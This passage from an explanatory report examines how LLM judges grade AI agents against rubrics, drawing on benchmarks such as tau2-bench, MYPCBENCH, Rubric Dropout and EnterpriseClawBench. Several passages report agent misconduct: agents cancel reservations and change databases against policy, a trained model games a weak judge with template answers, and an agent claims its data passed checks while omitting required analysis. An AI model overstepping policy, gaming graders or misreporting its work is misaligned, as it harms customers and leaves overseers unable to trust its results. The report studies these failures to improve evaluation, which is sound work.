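A 95% rate may be optimistic. In the sample of ShellBench decisions that people checked, the judge passed 186 of the 202 criteria that people counted as met, or 92%. At that rate, flawless work would pass every one of 20 independent criteria only 19% of the time.

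RubricEval measures accuracy on much harder cases. Pan, Lin and colleagues started with criteria from existing tests of how well models follow instructions. They had four strong models grade each answer against the whole list of criteria, and threw out every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then graded the disputed criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, the item went into an Easy set of 2,034. If they still disagreed, two more judges read the arguments and decided, and the item went into a Hard set of 1,452 if those two agreed.

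The table shows balanced accuracy for the four judges tested on both sets. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |

The researchers had removed the criteria that judges find easy, so these accuracy rates aren't typical. The reference verdicts are uncertain too, since they matched people's verdicts on only 85% of a sample of 160. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on the Hard set, 84.8%, but it was one of the two judges that settled the reference verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro came next with 83.0%.

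The Easy and Hard sets are still useful for thinking about rules that require every criterion to pass. Suppose a judge is right 98% of the time on 18 easy criteria and 60% of the time on 2 hard ones. Flawless work passes all 18 easy criteria 70% of the time, but passes all 20 only 25% of the time. A person could remove most of these wrong failures by checking just the two hard criteria.

Pan and colleagues also compared separate prompts with a single prompt for the whole list. With reasoning, GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% with separate prompts and 70.4% with one prompt. This agrees with the results from Huynh and colleagues, but the selection of items favours separate prompts, because the researchers put an item in the Easy set if models disagreed about it in a single prompt and agreed when they graded it separately. Separate prompts also did better on the Hard set, where this objection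 is weaker.

### How two benchmarks keep score

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) combines verdicts in two ways. It tests agents on errands they run on a simulated computer belonging to a fictional office manager, with his emails, bank account and calendar. Each of the 184 tasks has 3 to 13 weighted criteria. The rubric score is the weighted average across a task's criteria, and the perfect rate is the share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion.

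| Agent's model | Rubric score | Perfect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.1% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 42.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.0% | 2.7% |

Both rules rank the models in the same order, but the gaps between the models differ. GPT-5.4 mini leads Qwen 3.5 35B by 6 points on the rubric score, yet it completes two and a half times as many tasks perfectly.

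In one task, the user asks the agent to check that a colleague is in his contacts and then send her $100 with a note. An agent that wrote a fine note but paid the wrong person could still earn partial credit, so the perfect rate is closer to what the user cares about here. The rubric score has an advantage for a developer checking whether last week's change helped, because it shows improvements on tasks that the agent still doesn't finish.

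Longer lists of criteria also lower the perfect rate. With a judge that is right 95% of the time, flawless work would get a perfect score 86% of the time on a task with 3 criteria and 51% of the time on a task with 13. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect rate fell from 66% on tasks with one application to 36% on tasks with seven or more. The larger tasks probably have more criteria, so some of that fall could come from the judge's mistakes.

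*AgencyBench* sets a pass threshold of 60% for each task. If an agent scores lower, a simulated user tells it which criteria it missed so that it can try again. The table compares average scores with pass rates after at most one round of feedback for four of the nine models.

| Agent's model | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 47.7% | 15.6% |
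| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 28.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 38.6% | 28.1% |

Claude 4.5 Opus ranks second of the nine on average score but sixth on pass rate, while GLM-4.6 ranks sixth on average score and ties for first on pass rate. The two rankings can differ because pass rate ignores how far each score is above or below the threshold. An agent that scores 55% on every task has a higher average than one that scores 100% on four tasks in ten and 0% on the rest, but it never passes if the threshold is above 55%.

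The reversal may be partly luck. Every published pass rate is a multiple of 1/32, and AgencyBench groups its tasks into 32 scenarios, so GLM-4.6 probably passed nine scenarios and Claude 4.5 Opus five. The average scores may also include work that the agents improved after more feedback.

A threshold also lets a small grading error change the result when the score is close to it. Suppose a recommendation deserves 0.70 on 20 criteria and the pass mark is 0.60. If the judge's errors are normally distributed with the standard deviations calculated earlier, it would wrongly fail the recommendation about 7% of the time if the errors were independent and about 25% of the time if their correlation were 0.2. A company could have a person review scores between, say, 0.50 and 0.70. It could also keep every individual verdict so that it can recalculate old scores if it later changes the weights or the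 pass mark.

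## Consistent grading and correct grading

The score can be wrong even if a judge gets every verdict right and the company combines the verdicts sensibly, because the criteria may cover the wrong things. Making criteria easier to apply can cause this. The judges agree more, so reliability rises, but the score becomes a worse measure of whether the recommendation is good.

Suppose the company wants the agent to check what the supplier has charged. Judges disagree about how thorough the check has to be, so the company writes the criterion "It cites at least five invoices." Any judge can verify that, but an agent can cite five invoices and still miss the €900 double charge.

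A rubric can also leave out something important. Say the supplier's draft of the new contract allows a 15% price increase after three months. The person who wrote the criteria hadn't seen the draft, so no criterion mentions the increase. A recommendation to sign can then meet every criterion, and the judges will all agree that it does.

The criterion "It opens each invoice in turn" is also easy to apply, but it would fail an agent that found the double charge by writing a short program to compare all the invoices. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) explains that several agent benchmarks check the final database state and the agent's last message, rather than its steps, because different sequences of tool calls can satisfy the same request.

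Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, include all of these among nine rubric faults they identified from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. They call a rubric "hackable" if an answer can earn full marks by inflating a count or some other surface feature, and "rigid" if it demands more than the task does.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rigid rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its 16 criteria include requirements that the answer contain the exact phrase "ligament laxity", have a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and use each of two medical synonyms at least twice. Judges would rarely disagree about whether an answer meets these criteria, but a doctor who replied "between one and four, most often at two or three" would answer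 the question and fail most of the rubric.

### Judges can agree more without being more accurate

*Agreement Without Alignment* tested whether clarifying a rubric brings LLM judges closer to people or only to one another. It used three datasets that already had human grades: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chat replies (USR). Claude Opus 5.5 split the grading guidelines for the summaries and chat replies into narrower clauses. Together with HealthBench's 34 existing criteria, these clauses made 75 sub-criteria.

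Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google graded a fifth of the material clause by clause. The researchers calculated how often each pair of judges disagreed on each clause. Opus then rewrote the clauses with the most disagreement, up to five per rubric and never more than half of a rubric's clauses. It saw the items the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons, but no human grades.

Almost any rewriting might raise agreement, so the researchers also had Opus rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest. The judges graded the remaining material using each version of the rubric. The table gives the differences, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

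| Dataset | Agreement among judges, compared with the original rubric | Agreement among judges, compared with rewriting random clauses | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
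| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The table reports agreement among judges as Krippendorff's alpha. The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so the sizes of its values can't be compared across datasets or with alpha.

On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting random clauses had almost no effect, so the choice of clauses evidently matters. But the judges' ratings came no closer to the experts' ratings.

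This probably happened because the editor had to choose one reading of each ambiguous clause without knowing which reading the human graders had used. In the contract task, judges might disagree about whether one quote is enough for a price comparison. An editor could settle this by writing "at least three quotes". The judges would then agree with one another, but they would all fail recommendations that the company's buyers accept, because the company allows a single quote for small contracts.

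The evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers decided in advance to count only changes in alpha of at least 0.05, and only the change on SummEval was that large. On HealthBench, Opus rewrote just 5 of the 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the graded items, so the overall figures could hardly have moved much. The fall in agreement with people there was not statistically significant after correction for nine comparisons. The study also did not show that agreement with people stayed the same on SummEval, since the interval allows for a small loss or a small gain. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, which may have helped them read its wording in the same way.

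In a more worrying secondary result, the judges agreed with people slightly less on all three datasets after Opus rewrote the contested clauses than after it rewrote random ones. The differences were between 0.007 and 0.022, and all three intervals include zero, though the one for SummEval only barely does. The paper recommends using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then consulting human grades or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

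Judges can also agree on a plain mistake. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested a criterion under which a response should fail if it asks the user for more information. The test response consisted entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, but then gave the verdict "met". GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict.

### A judge can repeat the same mistake

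A developer might run one judge twice to see whether its verdicts are stable. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows how little this can reveal. Im ran agents through 2,160 customer-service conversations in tau2-bench, a benchmark where the agent can change an airline's or a shop's database. The benchmark's own scoring checks the final database and the actions the task requires against an answer key. Im compared this scoring with the verdicts of GPT-4.1 mini, which saw the conversation and the agent's tool calls but not the answer key or the company's policy.

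The judge repeated its verdict on 98.2% of the conversations but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2%. Nearly all the disagreement was in one direction:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark passed | 1,136 | 17 |
| Benchmark failed | 929 | 78 |

Kappa, calculated from these counts, is about 0.07, barely better than chance. The 98.2% is also less impressive because the judge passed almost everything. A judge that passed conversations at random at the same rate would repeat its verdict about 90% of the time.

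In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the judge marks the exchange as a pass.

Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. They confirmed 11 in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database, all of which GPT-4.1 mini had passed. Im then tried stronger judges, gave them full transcripts instead of shortened ones, and tested each with and without the policy document. He also tested a simple rule that uses no language model. It looks up whether the task calls for a change to the database, checks whether the agent made one, and fails the conversation if the two don't match.

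| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The policy document didn't help the weaker judges, and it made the strongest one so strict that it failed most of the good conversations. The benchmark's scoring also failed 9 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct.

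The rule was certain to catch all 11 cases, so they don't show that it is a better judge. Im counted a case only if the annotators rejected the agent's decision and the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, and the rule fails every conversation with such a change. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which the annotators thought the agent had wrongly made, withheld or mishandled a change. The rule caught 24 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy, caught 34. In 25 of the 29 that the rule missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but got its content or timing wrong.

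The rule also used part of the answer key, which the judges didn't have. Im suggests that a company could supply this information by specifying which types of request should lead to a change. That would work for a question about opening hours, but not for airline cancellations, because an airline allows some and forbids others. Someone would have to apply the policy to each case, which is the hard part of the judge's job.

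Eleven cases are also very few. A judge that passed only three quarters of forbidden changes would still pass 11 in a row about 4% of the time, even if the cases were independent. Im designed the study, wrote the rule and was one of the two annotators, and the other worked at the same company. The annotators disagreed about at least one label in 62 of the 120 conversations and settled their disagreements in a meeting. However, the judge also passed all 10 forbidden changes they had independently agreed on, and Im has released the original labels. The comparison with the benchmark's scoring covers all 2,160 conversations and doesn't depend on these labels.

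The study is most useful as a guide to choosing what to check. One narrow question is whether the agent changed the database when it shouldn't have, and a customer can lose their flight if the answer is wrong. If the agent in the contract task can send emails, the company should check whether it accepted the supplier's terms without the finance director's approval. A judge asked whether the whole run went well could easily miss that. The company would need separate criteria for the terms themselves, because an approved renewal can still state the wrong price.

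### Testing whether a criterion is relevant

A company can also examine the criteria before any judge uses them. Educational researchers have long asked panels of experts which items on a test are essential. If $n_e$ of $N$ experts call an item essential, its content validity ratio is

$$\frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the experts call the item essential and −1 if none do. If four out of five do, it is 0.6.

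Aich and colleagues automated this with GPT-5.5, which plays five experts for each task. For a task about heart patients in ambulances, the panel includes a cardiologist and a paramedic who audits records. The simulated experts also propose objectives for the task, then rate each criterion against each objective from 0 to 3. A criterion's relevance is its highest average rating on any objective.

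A model that finds everything relevant would rate any rubric highly, so the panel also rates some good criteria and some impostors. The impostors are criteria from a neighbouring subject (in the contract task, perhaps "It states when the office lease ends"), general statements about quality ("It is clear and well organised") and criteria from an unrelated field ("It lists the drug's side effects"). If "It cites at least five invoices" scores no higher than "It is clear and well organised", the company should probably rewrite the criterion about invoices.

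To test their measures, Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by human experts and planted one kind of fault at a time, making 720 faulty versions. When they replaced half the criteria with surface features such as keywords or length, the average content validity ratio fell by 2.8 standard deviations. A simple statistical classifier that used 17 measures identified the planted fault 75% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 identified it 57% of the time by reading the rubrics, but the comparison is unfair to Opus because the classifier was trained on labelled examples and had data on how each measure had changed from the clean rubric, while Opus had only the task and one version of the rubric.

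Relevance scores can also mislead. Merging two criteria into one raised a measure of average relevance, because a broader criterion touches more of the task's objectives. A developer who chose rubrics by this measure alone would end up with compound criteria, which are hard for judges to apply.

Aich and colleagues also compared the experts' weights with the GPT-5.5 panel's judgments. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare the two, the weights tended to be higher on criteria the panel judged less essential. They describe these rubrics as weighted backwards. But people with professional experience wrote the rubrics, so the weights may be right and the panel wrong. As with the rewritten clauses in *Agreement Without Alignment*, a model's judgments can't establish what the experts meant.

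The simulated experts also see only the task instruction. They would know that the agent has to recommend whether to renew a contract, but not that the supplier's draft allows a 15% price increase, so they couldn't notice that the rubric leaves out the increase. Buyers who had read the folder could notice this, and they could rate the criteria and impostors just as the simulated experts do.

### When a model trains on the criteria

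A weak criterion does more damage if developers train a model to satisfy it. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer medical questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them against a rubric averaging about 30 criteria, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the model on HealthBench questions it hadn't trained on. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these answers with the same rubrics.

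Both scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Sonnet's falling score doesn't prove that the answers got worse, because Sonnet is also a model. But a constant difference in strictness wouldn't explain why its score fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. The answers also suggest a real decline. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran until it hit the length limit. The trained model seems to have learned a template that GPT-4o-mini accepted for criteria such as "well-organized".

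Both judges used the same criteria, so the gap between them comes from how they applied the criteria. It can't show harm to qualities that the rubrics leave out. The study also didn't include a model trained on overall grades, so it doesn't show that explicit criteria are easier to exploit than an overall grade.

The remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of the rubric at each training step. With $m_k = 1$ for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that goes, the weighted average becomes

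$$S = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

with weights $w_k$ and verdicts $v_k$ as before. All 16 answers to a question face the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

Suppose two answers each beat a third by 4 points, one by meeting a single criterion worth 4 points and the other by meeting four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points. But the single-criterion lead disappears half the time, while the four-criterion lead disappears only one time in 16. Training should therefore reward a broad improvement more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

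The table gives Sonnet's average score between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had begun.

| Model size and subject | Full rubric | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

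The gains on science are fairly large, but the medical ones may be mostly luck. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4B medical model with half the criteria removed, which the researchers trained twice. It gained three points in one run (26.2) and nothing in the other (23.1).

Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With half the criteria removed, the 8B model's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric. Stopping training at the peak would have given a better result than either, 67.5% on the full rubric. But a developer would need a stronger judge, such as Sonnet, to tell when the peak has passed, and Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

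Near-duplicate criteria make random removal less effective. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raised Sonnet's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

### An explicit standard can be corrected

None of this shows that a company should go back to the criterion "The recommendation is sound." A judge applying it may also reward the wrong things, and nobody can check, because the judge's standard isn't written down. Anyone who reads the rubric for nursemaid's elbow can see that the required section title is silly and delete it. The relevance tests also need written criteria.

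Recording the reason for each verdict also helps. In some of Im's runs, a language model checked each proposed database change before the agent could make it. In one run, the model rejected a legitimate change to a customer's order five times, repeatedly objecting that the conversation didn't confirm that the order was still pending. The verdicts were consistent but wrong, and because the model had stated a specific objection, Im could check it against the record. Im found that the software gave the model only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status was at character 950.

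Someone still has to look for the mistake. Agreement among judges doesn't give anyone a reason to look, but an expert's overall verdict can give them one. If an experienced buyer rejects a recommendation that met every criterion, the company can ask why, learn about the 15% price increase, and add a criterion for it.

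## Grading work that depends on internal company data

An experienced buyer can reject a recommendation that meets every criterion, because she knows things about the company that aren't in the rubric. A survey of judging methods, also titled *Agent-as-a-Judge*, points out that an ordinary LLM judge treats the work and the supplied context as complete evidence. Broad and narrow criteria both have problems when the right answer depends on a company's own rules.

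A judge that doesn't know the company's standard will use a general one when given a broad criterion such as "The recommendation is sound and follows company policy". For example, if the company accepts a single quote for small contracts, the judge may still fail a recommendation based on one quote, because common purchasing advice is to collect several.

A narrow criterion can contain the company's rule, for example "It names the finance director as the person who must approve the contract." But only someone who knows that the current policy has replaced the old one can write that criterion. If the company later raises the approval limit from €50,000 back to €75,000, the department head can approve this €60,000 contract again, and the judge will fail every correct recommendation until somebody updates the criterion. The criterion can also be too strict from the start. If the finance director's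 deputy may sign when the director is away, the judge would fail a recommendation that names the deputy, even though it could be right.

### What the judge doesn't know

| What the judge may lack | Example from the contract task |
|---|---|
| Which document is in force | The folder holds two purchasing policies with different approval limits |
| Unwritten practice | Buyers accept a single quote for small contracts |
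| Who may approve what | A contract worth €60,000 needs the finance director |
| What the agent may disclose to whom | The finance director may see the highest price the company would pay, but the supplier may not |

Telling the judge to follow the newest document doesn't always work. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) built *BizAgentBench*, a test for agents, from the procedures of a large payments company. They point out that old guidance often stays accessible after it has been replaced, and that rules that seem to conflict may cover different products, regions or periods. For instance, an expired insurance policy can still cover an accident that happened during its term. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) tests agents on a similar problem, with outdated values left beside current ones in a collection of 7,140 records.

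Even strong models do badly when nothing in the data marks the right record. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated the sales, support and project records of a fictional company and tested six models, each in two agent programs. One question asked which of several renewal proposals a customer had signed. Another required the agent to notice that one of two project lists had stopped changing. Across these two questions, the agents answered correctly in one of 72 runs. Agents built on the two strongest models made fewer tool calls on these questions than on the other six, and never declined to answer.

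In a third question, two sales systems listed different amounts for the same deal, and a field in one system identified the other as the authority. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six runs, while the other models did so in only one of 30. Such a label evidently helps, at least with the strongest model, and a company can add one to its purchasing policy in a minute.

The researchers work at Eon, which develops the benchmark, and they tested only eight questions on one generated company. They also chose the rules that determine the correct answers. For example, they treat the proposal whose price was still valid on the signing date as the "signed" one, but a real salesperson might honour an expired price. The study tests agents that answer questions, though a judge that has to find the current policy itself faces much the same search.

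Unwritten practice is harder to label. In another of these questions, the contract record shows that a customer is owed no discount for poor service. But on a recorded call, a salesperson had promised five percentage points off for every month with an urgent support ticket, up to 15, and the customer had reached the maximum. Agents found the right answer in 10 of 36 runs. If an employee wrote a criterion from the contract record alone, it would require "no discount", and the judge would fail the correct answers. This promise was recorded, but a habit that buyers learned from one another may leave no record for the agent or the judge to find.

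Answering a question about approval can require many sources. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) gives an example in which deciding how to handle one invoice may require the procurement policy, an operating procedure, software documentation, a subsidiary's own instructions and past exceptions. Zhao and colleagues add that an approval counts only if it covers the actual terms, comes from someone with the authority to give it, and arrives before the agent acts.

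In BizAgentBench, code checks the company's rules throughout the run, because a violation may not show in the final result. If an account must always hold at least $20, an agent that empties it has broken the rule even if a refund later restores the balance. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, achieved the customer's goal in 42.0% of runs but did so without breaking a rule in only 32.7%. The checks can be exact and still accept different valid routes. But the researchers left out any rule whose meaning or scope they couldn't establish, and a company that has to grade a real contract can't do that.

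What a message may disclose depends on who receives it. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that write workplace messages include the necessary information and leave out what the recipient shouldn't see. Across nine models, 16–51% of cases contained at least one improper disclosure. The LLM judge only had to decide whether a message disclosed a given item, and it agreed with people on 83–91% of these decisions.

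The judge's task was this simple because each item was already labeled "essential" or "sensitive". A language model created the items and labels, and human annotators agreed with 82.5–95.0% of them. The labels therefore reflect norms that people from many workplaces might share. A company that lets all staff see one another's salaries would need different labels, and a judge could not infer that from the message alone.

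Comparing the judge with people won't reveal what the judge doesn't know if the people don't know it either. For one part of *EnterpriseBench* (2026), three people scored 500 transcripts of consulting tasks with the same information as the LLM judge, and the scores agreed closely. This comparison is a fair test of how the judge applies a rubric. But in the contract task, three outsiders who had seen only the old policy would agree with the judge that the department head may approve the contract.

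### Criteria written by experts

One remedy is to have experts write the criteria. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) compared expert-written criteria with model-written ones on the same work. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) had to build working websites from designs made in Figma. LLM judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI then scored the records of 92 runs from 1 to 5 on each criterion.

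| | Eight model-written criteria | Four expert-written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of score levels | General, from "Inadequate" to "Expert" | Based on events visible in the record |
| Average kappa between judges | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |

(This version of kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. It isn't comparable with the kappas for yes/no verdicts in earlier sections.)

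One of the experts' criteria concerns the file where a developer stores a site's colours, fonts and spacing. To earn a 3, the file must cover at least four of six kinds of value, and the site's code must use it. A 4 also requires, among other things, that the agent created the file before building the parts of the page, which the judge can check in the record. If the scale only had labels from "Inadequate" to "Expert", the judge would have to decide what expert work looks like.

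The rubric that produced more agreement had half as many criteria, which is evidence against the idea that a longer list makes judges more consistent. But the two rubrics also differed in who wrote them, the scope of their criteria and how they described the score levels, so the comparison doesn't show why the shorter one did better. A language model asked to write four criteria with observable boundaries might have done just as well. Nearly all of the gain in agreement came from the two pairs of judges that include Gemini. Claude and GPT agreed about equally well with both rubrics.

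Agreement also varied across the experts' four criteria, with a kappa of 0.67 for how the agent tested the site and 0.34 for how it organised the parts of the page. The published definitions come from a later version of the rubric. In them, a 4 for testing requires that the agent opened a preview and fixed something after looking at it. A 4 for organisation requires visible planning and full coverage of each part's variants, which leaves more to interpretation. This fits the earlier evidence that judges agree more on what they can observe.

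These figures all measure how well LLM judges agree with each other, not with experts. To compare the judges with an expert, Gupta and Chandwani had one expert compare 135 pairs of finished sites without knowing which agent had built them or how the judges had scored them. The expert preferred Codex's site in 57% of the comparisons that included it, Claude Code's in 55% and Gemini CLI's in 31%. The judges also ranked Gemini CLI last, which the researchers take as support for their scores. But two random rankings of three agents would put the same agent last a third of the time.

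On individual runs, the judges' scores barely matched the expert's. Kappa was 0.06 for the scores based on the four criteria. This is partly understandable, because those criteria cover how the agent worked and the expert saw only the result. But a separate judge scored screenshots of the finished sites against the original designs, and its kappa with the expert was only 0.08. In a second test, on teaching videos, a judge and human experts chose the same outcome in 52% of 275 comparisons, a kappa of 0.08. The researchers suspect that the judge gave too much credit for polish.

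We also can't use the expert's preferences to determine whether the new criteria were more accurate than the old ones, because the study compares the two rubrics only by agreement among judges. The experts' criteria may have made the judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with the experts, as happened with the rewritten clauses in *Agreement Without Alignment*.

The criteria can also penalise a valid alternative route, because they were based on the same expert-written guide that the agents were given to follow. In seven matched pairs of runs, access to the guide raised the average score by 0.33 points, but some gain is almost guaranteed when the criteria reward the guide's steps. Only two of the seven runs without the guide produced a site that could go online, which is a less circular result.

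Chandwani works for Metaphi, a company in the field, while Gupta is independent. The tasks, criteria and expert preferences are public, so others can check the results. For a company with its own rules, a more important limitation is that the criteria describe good front-end engineering in general. A capable outside engineer could have written them, but would not know from professional experience that this company's approval limit is €50,000.

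### Can a model learn the rules by reading?

Insiders' time is expensive, so a company might prefer to let a model read its files and write the criteria. Code repositories are useful for testing this because each has its own conventions, and hidden tests can show whether a change works.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real bug reports and feature requests from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Two small models each wrote 16 possible solutions to every problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each problem's code repository and wrote a weighted list of yes/no criteria, then GPT-5 graded the solutions without running them. The table shows how often the highest-scoring solution passed the hidden tests.

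| How the solution was chosen | Solutions by Qwen3-32B | Solutions by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| One overall score from a judge | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Criteria written without the repository | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Criteria written after exploring the repository | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Best possible choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Writing the criteria with access to the repository improved the result by 4.0 percentage points in one case and 1.4 in the other. On Qwen3-32B's solutions, criteria written without the repository did no better than a single overall score, so dividing the judgment into separate criteria helped only when they drew on the repository.

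The gains of 1.4 and 4.0 points are small. They amount to 7 and 20 problems out of 500, and the smaller gain could be chance. But the experiment may understate the value of access, because the repositories are well-known public projects and much of their code was probably in Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data. That data would include far less about a private company's files.

Without access to the code, the model wrote a criterion saying that a solution should modify the file "that contains HTML generation logic" for keyboard shortcuts. After exploring the code, it named the class and the file to change. The second version is much easier to check, but a programmer could sometimes fix the problem in another place.

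Researchers graded the original human-written fixes, which all pass the tests, using criteria written by leading models. The fixes received average scores above 0.8. The recurring exception was criteria about where to make the change, which were sometimes too strict for the human fix to meet. The researchers also had GPT-5 review solutions that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It considered 54% of the failed criteria useful, often because they pointed to a missed cause or an untested case. The other 46% had faults such as demanding one particular fix or repeating another criterion. These classifications are only a rough guide because a model made them.

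Writing the criteria cost about $0.25 per problem, and grading a solution cost less than a cent, so a company could afford to have a model draft criteria for every contract. But a company's folder may hold two policies and no record of which one people follow, whereas a repository contains the code that actually runs. A model that picked the old policy would write a clear, specific criterion that names the wrong approver.

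### Tasks from a real company

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its test tasks on requests that employees of an AI startup gave to an AI agent from March to May 2026. The startup has more than 100 employees. An automated process found 5,291 candidate tasks and kept 852. It removed requests that were too short, depended on missing files or dead links, or were too unclear to rewrite as a complete task.

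That last filter makes the tasks fair to the agents, but it also removes some of the work that depends most on shared knowledge. In one rejected example, an employee had told the agent to deliver something automatically, and the agent had asked what the employee meant, which a colleague might have known. Even with such requests removed, agents scored lower on marketing and finance tasks than on most others. After inspecting the tasks, the researchers suggest that company-specific conventions may be part of the reason, along with the heavy reading these tasks require.

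The automated process also generated the rubrics. Simple rules check matters such as whether the agent delivered the right type of file and whether it opens. An LLM judge then grades the content under five general headings, with details for the particular task. In one example, an employee supplied two spreadsheets and asked the agent to reconcile and analyse the company's revenue, costs and cash flow. This is a shortened version of the rubric:

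| Heading | Weight | Requirement for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | Figures match the source files, and there is evidence for how the agent handled cells with errors |
| Fit to the request | 0.20 | The work reconciles and analyses the data, using both files |
| Coverage and depth | 0.20 | It covers revenue, cost, profit, errors and cash flow |
| Practical use | 0.20 | Finance staff can reuse the spreadsheet and act on its advice about errors |
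| Coherence | 0.10 | Business lines are easy to follow and financial terms are consistent |

The agent reported that all the data had passed its checks, but it did not clearly address the errors and left out the cash-flow analysis. The judge gave the work a score of 0.66. A judge using a criterion such as "the analysis is good" could easily have missed the omission.

The rubric still depends on inferences from the request and the files. One spreadsheet was full of error messages and the other had normal values, so the rubric requires the agent to compare them. The employee may have wanted that comparison, or may have uploaded the second file only to replace the broken first one, in which case there would be no reason to compare them. The two purchasing policies in the contract folder present the same difficulty, which someone who was there could easily resolve.

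To test the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regrade the same work and had people grade 48 items. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, compares two graders' rankings and runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

| Work graded | Sonnet and GPT-5.4 | Sonnet and people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.918 | 0.790 |
| Images of pages, slides and spreadsheets | 0.866 | −0.259 |

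The judge followed human opinion fairly well on text. On visual work, the two models agreed with each other, but Sonnet's ranking had no useful correlation with the human ranking. There were only 24 visual items, so the true correlation could be slightly positive, but a strong one is very unlikely. The comparison between the models also covers 32 combinations of model and agent program, and including some very weak ones makes a high correlation easier to get. Even so, a company that checked its visual judge only against another model would have missed the mismatch with human rankings.

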